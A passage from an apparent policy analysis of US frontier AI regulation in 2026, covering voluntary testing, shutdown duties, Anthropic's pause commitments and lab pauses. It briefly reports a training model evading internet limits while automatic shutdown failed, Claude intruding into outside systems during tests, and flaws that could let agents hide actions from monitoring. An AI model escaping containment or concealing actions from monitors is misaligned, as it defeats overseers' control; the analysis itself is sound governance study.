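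According to CSIS, the directive would also have excluded staff from Britain's institute unless they had an exemption. A rule meant to protect national security could have removed the testers best placed to give a second opinion.

### Control without a published rule

Citing two unnamed people, CNBC reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). The administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases by private companies. Both accounts could be accurate if officials make requests and labs prefer not to refuse them.

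The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But it did not disclose the document, the measurements or the date when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

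It had still not released the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the system "de facto" licensing. Conner asks which models the system covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The British test of Astra suggests that such sharing was possible for at least one model that summer.

The law firm Ropes & Gray had already described the order in June as voluntary in form but with a substantial apparatus behind it (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The uncertainty also bothered companies. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted rules like Biden's.

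The reports of informal control are credible because critics with opposite politics, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more regulation, and the libertarian Cato Institute, make much the same complaint. Cato's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says the executive has kept the ability to stop releases while claiming to give it up. How many models officials have delayed, and for how long, remains unknown.

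### What the Super Intelligence Force has changed

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role. Under its charter, the force is also to suggest ways to improve the federal response to incidents using existing powers. The report is due in February 2027.

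Apart from demanding incident reports, the force has mostly set deadlines for promises that labs had already made. On 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House Accord met officials and agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither deadline concerns government testing, which officially remains voluntary.

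But the threat behind the voluntary system has become more explicit. Cato reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the force, has said the government would probably reimpose export controls on a company that did not "cooperate".

The US center that does the testing is weak. An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, found that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. Both could happen, but outsiders will find it hard to tell if they do while the center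 isn't publishing its research.

### Two measures with different scores

Voluntary testing and compulsory review need separate scores for ambiguity and conflict, and classifying either one is a matter of judgement. The voluntary agreements look like an experimental measure in Matland's scheme, because they are ambiguous on many points, including what a lab must do about a bad result, and no lab appears to have fought them publicly. However, measures of this type should spread fast, and the last three labs were slow to join.

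Compulsory review, as Hassett described it, was closer to the symbolic type because it was both vague and contested. "Proven safe" could mean almost anything, and the industry was pushing for a 14-day window before the president signed. Adoption of a symbolic measure is predicted to be patchy and to depend on which side has the stronger coalition, and the White House did back down.

The events that followed are harder to fit into a model of how officials carry out policies, because officials seem to have exercised control that no published policy provided for. The June directive is also evidence against the prediction that coercion needs fairly clear requirements, because a government that can restrict one product at a time doesn't have to define a breach in advance.

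### Whether to make testing compulsory

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the work. On 10 November, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require labs to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

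*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three further proposals, of which only the SAFE AI Act is bipartisan. Gottheimer's bill, which is not one of the three, also has a sponsor from each party.

| Proposal | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies, if the lab agrees | None under the order |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, within 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
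| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the lab | Commerce Secretary can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lab needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |

Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that President Trump's main objection to tighter regulation is that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage. A 30-day review need not add much delay, though. OpenAI started releasing Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached Critical, and government testers could have worked during most of that period. Gottheimer's bill also generally lets a lab go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This protects labs from endless delay, but an overworked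 agency would let models through without finishing its reviews.

Cato objects that much of AI development and use is expression protected by the First Amendment, and that a future administration could punish a company whose model it considered "too woke" or biased. The danger is real, but it already exists under the informal system, where no statute limits the reasons officials may use. A law could list the permitted reasons and require a written decision that a court could review. Someone who shares Cato's concern could therefore support a narrow compulsory gate as an improvement on the current system.

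A required test before release would still need a standard for passing. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles, share the data and set national standards. Nobody has an equivalent for a model that behaves well in one simulation and badly in another. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body could publish what counts as a pass and revise the tests as models improve, leaving the government to act on the results. That would address Cato's complaint that there are no clear thresholds, but somebody would still have to pay for skilled testers, and the body would need protection from the labs' influence.

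Publishing the standard would also help outsiders judge the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs because of faith in institutions rather than verifiable evidence. When benchmarks are secret, outsiders must take the results largely on faith. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a full description of a weapons test could help somebody build the weapon, but an institute can still report how many runs it made and how often the model failed.

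The most serious weakness of a release gate is that it can't prevent harm that occurs before release. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so a review just before release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act handles this better than the other proposals because it also requires tests before a lab deploys a model internally.

Any of these bills will have trouble becoming law. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the new Congress. Even if every Democrat voted for it, a bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in January 2027, most of its measures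 would not take effect until mid-2028.

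## Shutdown duties and promises to pause

A review just before release comes too late if a model does harm during training. Four other measures could stop a model earlier. A law can require labs to be able to switch their models off. A lab can promise not to build or release a model whose risks it can't keep low enough. It can also pause when it sees a problem, without having promised to. Several labs can slow down together, by agreement or because a government requires it.

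As of December 2026, none of the three state laws on frontier AI required labs to be able to shut down a model. Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with a much narrower one, and the labs had not agreed on a joint slowdown. But OpenAI and Anthropic had halted training, testing or a release at least five times in total that year.

### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers, before they started training a large model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, according to the California Legislature's digest. The term covered the training run, the finished model and every derivative that the developer controlled. A derivative is a copy or an altered version, such as one that another company has trained further on its own data. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the clause was nicknamed the "kill switch".

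According to the California State Assembly's analysis, companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. This would have given the state some protection against a lab that couldn't or wouldn't stop its own training run.

The shutdown duty was hardest to apply to derivatives. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on a private machine that the developer can't shut down. If the duty had extended to those copies, no company could lawfully have published the weights of a covered model. Limiting the duty to derivatives that the developer controls avoids that result but leaves a large gap. If a criminal group downloaded an open-weight model and used it to attack power companies, the developer could comply fully with the law by switching off its own copies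 while the attacks continued. A legitimate start-up that adapted the same model wouldn't have needed a shutdown switch if it spent less than $10 million on the extra training.

The narrower duty is still easier to defend, because nobody can comply with an order to switch off a computer they don't control. Hospitals or utilities may come to depend on a model that a lab runs on its own servers, and an abrupt shutdown could hurt people. That risk is a reason for the lab to plan a shutdown carefully, but the lab should still be able to carry one out.

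Supporters thought the bill as a whole demanded little. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". That prediction has held so far, at least on shutdown duties. When Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025, committee amendments required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The California State Assembly's analysis pointed out that developers didn't need to have that ability. Neither the enacted law nor the acts in New York and Illinois contain a shutdown duty, and the Massachusetts committee dropped the kill switch from its bill.

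An incident at OpenAI suggests that the shutdown duties legislators gave up were useful. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that part of the problem was confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

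A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that its teams should pause any activity that set off a top-priority alert if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The September model only sent questions to an outside chatbot, but a lab that needs hours to stop that might need just as long to stop a model that is attacking a company. A legal duty would have given OpenAI another reason to test its switch beforehand.

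### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. The promise made no exception for what competitors were doing.

Anthropic had already made a similar promise. Its first policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

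Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says the industry should make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic supports that standard, but says of its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out two situations in which Anthropic will still delay.

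In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic will then delay until it can make the strong argument, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". For now, the policy defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

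In the second situation, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then delay until it has matched their safeguards.

Neither promise applies to the most likely situation. If Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of one another and one competitor has poor safeguards, Anthropic has no significant lead and not every competitor is safe, so it has not promised to wait. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead. But if they want to do so largely because other labs pose similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July.

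Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all the labs together. It said that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported. It admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

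Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the old text clearly set out when the company would pause and attached no condition about competitors. The commenter added that Anthropic could have included one if it had always meant the promise to depend on other labs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asked why any other lab should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

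The critics are right that a promise to pause matters most when it is hardest to keep, and Anthropic removed its promise for that case. Every lab could make Anthropic's argument, and if they all did, none would pause. But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because the company could rewrite it and eventually did. A narrow promise that a lab keeps may protect people better than a broad one that it drops under pressure, though nobody yet knows whether Anthropic will keep the narrow one.

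### Five pauses in 2026

In each case the lab itself made the decision, and no regulator is known to have ordered it.

| Lab and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Followed Claude's intrusions into three organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
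| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models | At most 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release of the model | No end date announced |
| Anthropic, November | None; the company wanted a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

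In its August pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, only for the latest models it planned to release. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Right after the breach, the company had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It restored restricted access fairly quickly, then checked each project before letting it resume. OpenAI said the security work caused "great cost and delays", which is plausible given how many Astra projects were still waiting in mid-August.

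Anthropic's August measures, described in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, targeted the activities most like those that had gone wrong. Claude had broken into outside systems during cyber evaluations, so the company halted the external evaluations.

The September pause at OpenAI covered much more. After the model's contact with the chatbot, the company stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume once it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own systems to look for other weaknesses. It also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one.

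OpenAI ended that pause and resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders had no way of knowing that the pause had ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length as 11 days, counting from the incident on 20 September. The wider pause began after the incident, so it was probably shorter.

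Even a pause of this length was useful. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that let them escape and reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws before restarting. But in October, METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

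OpenAI made a different kind of sacrifice when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, because it gave up sales of a nearly finished model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the five that doesn't appear to have been prompted by an incident or worrying result. The company postponed pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American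 labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, so they have only the company's word for how long the delay is. Its other actions are somewhat better evidence that it gave something up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller internal research continued, and Amodei admitted it would make up for part of the lost time. He also said the company would extend the delay if its security was still not good enough in January.

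### Two labs deciding whether to pause

Suppose labs A and B are about level, and each must decide whether to pause for three months to improve its safeguards. The invented numbers below stand for everything a lab cares about, including profits and the chance of a disaster. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

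If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too but 4 by continuing, because it takes the lead. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing whether or not B pauses, and the same is true for B. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both pausing.

An unconditional promise to pause commits A to the top row, so B can get 4 by not pausing, which leaves A with 0. This is essentially Anthropic's objection to its old policy. If A instead promises to pause only if B does, and can check, B gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to pause. The second promise in Anthropic's appendix works roughly this way, but it requires strong evidence about competitors' safeguards, which labs seldom have.

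An incident changes the payoffs. If A has just lost control of a model, continuing without repairs could bring lawsuits, lost customers or new government restrictions. If this lowers A's payoff by 2 whenever it continues, A gets 2 by continuing while B pauses, compared with 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A is then better off pausing whatever B does, even without a promise or agreement.

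This fits the four pauses that followed an incident or worrying behaviour in a model, but it fits the November delay less well. Amodei may give the risk of a disaster more weight than it has in these numbers, or six weeks may be too short for Anthropic to lose its position. He also believes caution can attract good staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then often become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that applicants may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

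### Calls to slow down together

A coordinated slowdown would move both labs to the top left of the table. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. He has called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

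*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a federal law. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure "widespread compliance". Labs would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a lab may use a new frontier model to help build its successors, to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly produces a better one.

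OpenAI's leaders replied within hours. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the company as echoing the call for guardrails. But Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. A waiting period would instead slow development without capping capability. The two companies agree that both should be restrained, but they have not yet agreed on how.

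Promises to pause also create a legal problem, because competitors who agree to develop products more slowly may look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's September proposal had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A statute would largely remove this problem, since labs would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. At the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press, and his main objection is that Chinese firms could gain an advantage. This concern is reasonable. Amodei, who recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The wait equals a third to a half of a six-month lead, and it would recur with each new model. The lead should shrink by less than that, though, because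 researchers could keep working during the wait with help from older models.

### Why labs pause but avoid binding themselves

Labs have kept the power to decide when to pause. OpenAI promises to respond to an unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" its work, and gives the August pause as an example. The company decides which risks are unacceptable, when to stop and when it has done enough to start again.

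Part of the reason is that it's unclear what should trigger a pause. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 of its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become too dangerous. A lab that commits to a badly chosen test could halt a harmless model and keep training a dangerous one. After an incident, the decision is much easier because everyone can see what went wrong.

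But labs can write a clear trigger when stopping causes little disruption. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is quite precise, and following it usually delays only one run. A lab could make an equally clear promise to stop all frontier training whenever a model reaches the live internet without permission. OpenAI did almost exactly this in September, but it does not appear to have promised to do so again.

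Anthropic's own waiting period is the best evidence about competition. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The measure is about equally clear at either length, so ambiguity can't explain the difference. Most likely, Anthropic will accept a short wait alone but wants its competitors to share a long one. Amodei has said the company may lengthen its wait over time, so 14 days could also be a cautious start.

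Competition therefore seems to be a larger obstacle than ambiguity. Amodei and Altman largely agree that labs should slow down, so this is only partly conflict in Matland's sense. Their interests still clash, because each company would gain if only the other had to slow down. They disagree more clearly with the White House, which has used its power to refuse a federal slowdown.

A binding promise to pause seems closest to the political type in Matland's scheme. A lab's temporary pause is hard to classify because it doesn't commit the lab to anything afterwards. The shutdown duty is also closest to the political type. Its requirements are fairly clear for models that a lab runs itself, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill that contained it, though perhaps because of the bill's other duties. The scheme would predict slow adoption of both binding promises and the shutdown duty.

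A federal waiting period would be a good test of whether American labs are reluctant to pause mainly because they compete with each other. If Congress proposed to bind them all equally and they still fought it, that competition could not be the main reason. They might still point to China, but then a similar commitment from Chinese labs should win them over.

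## Other explanations for the pace of adoption

Competition between labs seems to explain their reluctance to bind themselves to a pause better than ambiguity does. Other alternatives to Matland's two variables, ambiguity and conflict, are a measure's cost, who benefits from it, recent incidents, copying, state politics and the powers a government already has. A fair test of each explanation needs a case where it predicts something that those two variables don't.

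### Cost and fit with existing practice

The simplest alternative explanation is that measures pass when they cost labs little. That would explain CSIS's finding that modest bills close to industry practice did best, since a measure that labs already carry out adds almost nothing to their costs, even if it was expensive to set up.

Cost and conflict usually predict the same outcome, because companies fight expensive measures. The predictions differ when a measure is cheap but somebody powerful dislikes it. If cost determines adoption, such a measure should still spread.

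CSIS gives two examples of cheap measures that were not adopted everywhere. It describes whistleblower protection as highly effective and low-cost, yet New York dropped it, perhaps because the state's employment law already applied. Many of the nine texts also don't require labs to name a senior person to oversee the safety framework, although doing so costs almost nothing and compliance would be easy to judge. CSIS suggests that policymakers were reluctant to impose personal accountability and that companies resisted it.

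The second example supports conflict over cost as the explanation, as long as cost means money. An executive who could be blamed for a failure might call the requirement very costly, but if cost includes everything that anyone dislikes, the two explanations are the same.

The Illinois audit is fairly expensive, but it passed after legislators made it easier to accept. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Legislators also moved the date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. These changes reduced both the expected cost and some of the ambiguity, so we can't tell from the vote which mattered more.

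Labs can also adapt their safety measures to fit expected regulation. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that labs' published frameworks agree closely with the EU Code of Practice. Labs helped to shape the Code, but they also knew that regulation was coming and may have written their frameworks to suit it.

### Benefits that go mostly to others

A lab may neglect a measure because most of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that labs' policies concentrate on prevention, through tests, release decisions and limits on use. They contain much less on how labs, cloud companies, utilities and governments would respond together if prevention failed. That preparation benefits society broadly, but the burden falls on whoever must slow down or pay for standby capacity.

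A lab can have a financial reason to refuse a safety measure even if the plan is clear and nobody objects to it. Suppose an emergency response team would cost a lab $10 million a year and prevent $100 million in expected annual damage, of which only $4 million would have fallen on the lab. Society as a whole would gain $90 million, but the lab would lose $6 million. If a rival paid for a team that protected everyone, the lab would have even less reason to pay for its own.

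If this argument is right, labs will adopt measures that protect themselves before measures that protect others. More of the company policies METR compared cover the security of model weights than cover conditions for halting development, which is consistent with this prediction.

Mengesha also treats ambiguity partly as a result of these incentives. Unlike a clear trigger, a vague one leaves managers more freedom to decide later and preserves a lab's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with this, since it wrote an exact rule for stopping a single activity after an alert but kept its discretion over larger halts. If Mengesha is right, a vague text may spread quickly because labs have made sure, by keeping it vague, that it constrains them little.

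One remedy Mengesha proposes is a public registry of emergency scenarios. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Regulators could reward good plans with lighter supervision or access to public computing, and companies could forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised. Other fields already have similar systems, such as the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time.

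The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't test it on adoption data. All six measures impose costs on a few labs to protect many people, so the argument explains general underinvestment better than it explains why some measures spread faster than others. It is consistent with OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois audit, because a law imposes the costs on rivals too, but that doesn't explain why the trade associations still objected.

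### A timing test for incidents

Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to accept costly measures only after a harmful incident or a near miss. If incidents set the pace, regulators and labs would adopt measures soon after them, however ambiguous the measures are or however much conflict they cause, and those measures would address what went wrong.

| Step | Date | What was already public |
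|---|---|---|
| California's governor signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Neither Mythos nor the 2026 breaches |
| New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | Neither Mythos nor the 2026 breaches |
| Illinois House passes SB 315, including audits | 27 May 2026 | Mythos |
| President Trump signs the voluntary testing order | 2 June 2026 | Mythos |
| Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Mythos |
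| White House finishes its testing framework | 3 August 2026 | Mythos, and breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
| White House demands incident reports | About 9 October 2026 | All of these, and Anthropic's new disclosures |

California and New York adopted frontier laws before any of the events in the last column, so those events were not necessary for adoption. The Hugging Face breach can't explain the Illinois audit either, because the governor signed the bill three days before the breach began.

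Mythos may have helped the Illinois act pass. At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to the model and said that the country had already seen an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). But politicians often cite recent events to justify what they already wanted. The audit clause closely follows an older New York draft, so the idea came before Mythos, even if the votes came after it. Didech's examples also fit the act poorly, since a shooting would rarely meet its definition of a catastrophe.

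The effect on the White House is clearer. President Trump revoked Biden's testing order on his first day back in office, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the later change of mind to Mythos. By early May, officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). They were reacting to what the model could do rather than to any reported disaster.

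The shock of Mythos put testing on the White House's agenda, but the dispute over the burden on American companies probably limited what the final order included. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that Trump delayed the executive order because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, then issued a slimmed-down version a few weeks later.

SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) notes that the August framework followed OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures of breaches. The June order had already commissioned the framework, though, so the breaches may have made the work more urgent but can't explain why it started.

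The October reporting demand is the best evidence for the incident explanation. It came within days of Anthropic's disclosures and addressed the same problem, and the statement named Anthropic. The statement also told companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

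Without a link of that kind, timing is weak evidence that an incident led to a measure, because 2026 had so many incidents. Of the 92 days from 16 July to 15 October, 71 fell within 30 days after an event, counting only the July disclosures and OpenAI's incident of 20 September. A measure adopted on a random date in that period would have had about a 77% chance of appearing to follow an incident.

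Incidents seem to speed up decisions that one executive or official can make alone, such as the White House demand and the labs' own pauses. Their effect on legislation is less certain. California enacted two laws on AI auditors after the Hugging Face breach, but neither requires a lab to hire one. Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by July, so the bills of early 2027 will be a better test of whether incidents drive legislation. If they do, some of those bills should cover near misses or require labs to look for incidents, since the 2026 cases exposed both gaps.

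### Copying, shared people and the Brussels effect

A legislature can act faster by copying a text that another has already drafted. If copying explains the pace of adoption, a measure should spread quickly once a finished text exists, even if it remains as ambiguous or contested as before. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" of this kind, in which SB 53 became the benchmark and the New York and Massachusetts bills moved rapidly towards it. The effect was incomplete, because Illinois used the same template but added an audit.

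Some measures may also have spread from the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to regulate global markets without coercion, which it has because companies often apply its rules to their operations everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies change products they sell outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. Before the AI Act was final, they tentatively expected both effects for parts of it, and thought the *de facto* effect especially likely among large American companies with systems that the Act calls high-risk.

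Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, however, predicted only a limited Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, written soon after the Act's adoption, said it was too early to test the idea empirically but suggested that it overestimated the Act's influence. Chile may be a case outside frontier AI. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* gives it as an example of a legislature following the EU.

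CSIS accepts that the EU may have had some influence on American rules for frontier models, but its explanation is that overlapping networks of people and organizations developed the American and EU rules in parallel. EU negotiators were still working on their rules for these models when Biden's 2023 order appeared, and they used its compute threshold as a benchmark. American state legislators coordinated with one another. Many of the same civil society groups worked on the state bills and the EU Code, sometimes with money from the same philanthropic funders. Experts and companies also took part on both sides.

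The wording of the texts helps to show whether drafters copied one another or shared advisers. Copying tends to carry over accidents of drafting, such as the undefined term in both New York's and Illinois's ownership rules, while drafters who share advisers may express the same idea in different words. SB 53 and the EU Code share basic duties but differ in the details, which fits shared advisers better. American bills also became narrower over time, whereas one would expect them to move towards the EU's lower threshold and broader list of harms if legislators had been following the EU.

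The *de facto* form is harder to rule out, because a lab may use one set of safety practices for both markets. Something similar could happen within the United States. Lawmakers told WTOP News that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's population but about 40% of its AI market. Market size could therefore explain how a state law affects labs nationwide, but not why New York replaced its stricter bill with California's.

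Comparing many texts allows a more rigorous study of copying. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 1,804 state and federal AI bills and found that they often borrow language from one another and from model bills that outside groups write. For example, one bill in Congress closely resembled a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The data end in April 2025, before California passed SB 53, so they can't show how that law spread.

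Citations can also help show how policies spread between states. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) examines whether states' advice to schools cites the same outside organisations or other states. Citing other states would suggest that states learn from each other. More than 30 states have issued such guidance. The method would be harder to apply to frontier AI laws, because only three states have them and statutes seldom cite their sources.

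### State politics

Some states may be more willing and able to regulate AI than others. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, examined 385 state bills introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. It sorted the bills into three themes: protecting individuals, keeping information trustworthy, and building systems to govern AI. It then compared the states by the age of their population, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and the party that voters favour.

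Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of factors that states with the same outcome share. Two combinations went with high activity across all bills:

- a younger population and voters who lean Democratic;
- high income and a Democratic governor.

Low activity was associated with Republican-leaning voters, an older population with low income, or an older population with a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and institutions to act, while others are ideologically opposed to regulation.

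California, New York and Illinois belong to both high-activity groups, so the study's findings are consistent with where frontier laws have passed. But Maryland, New Jersey and Washington also belong to both and haven't passed one. State politics may help predict which states are likely to adopt such a law, but not which of them will do so or when.

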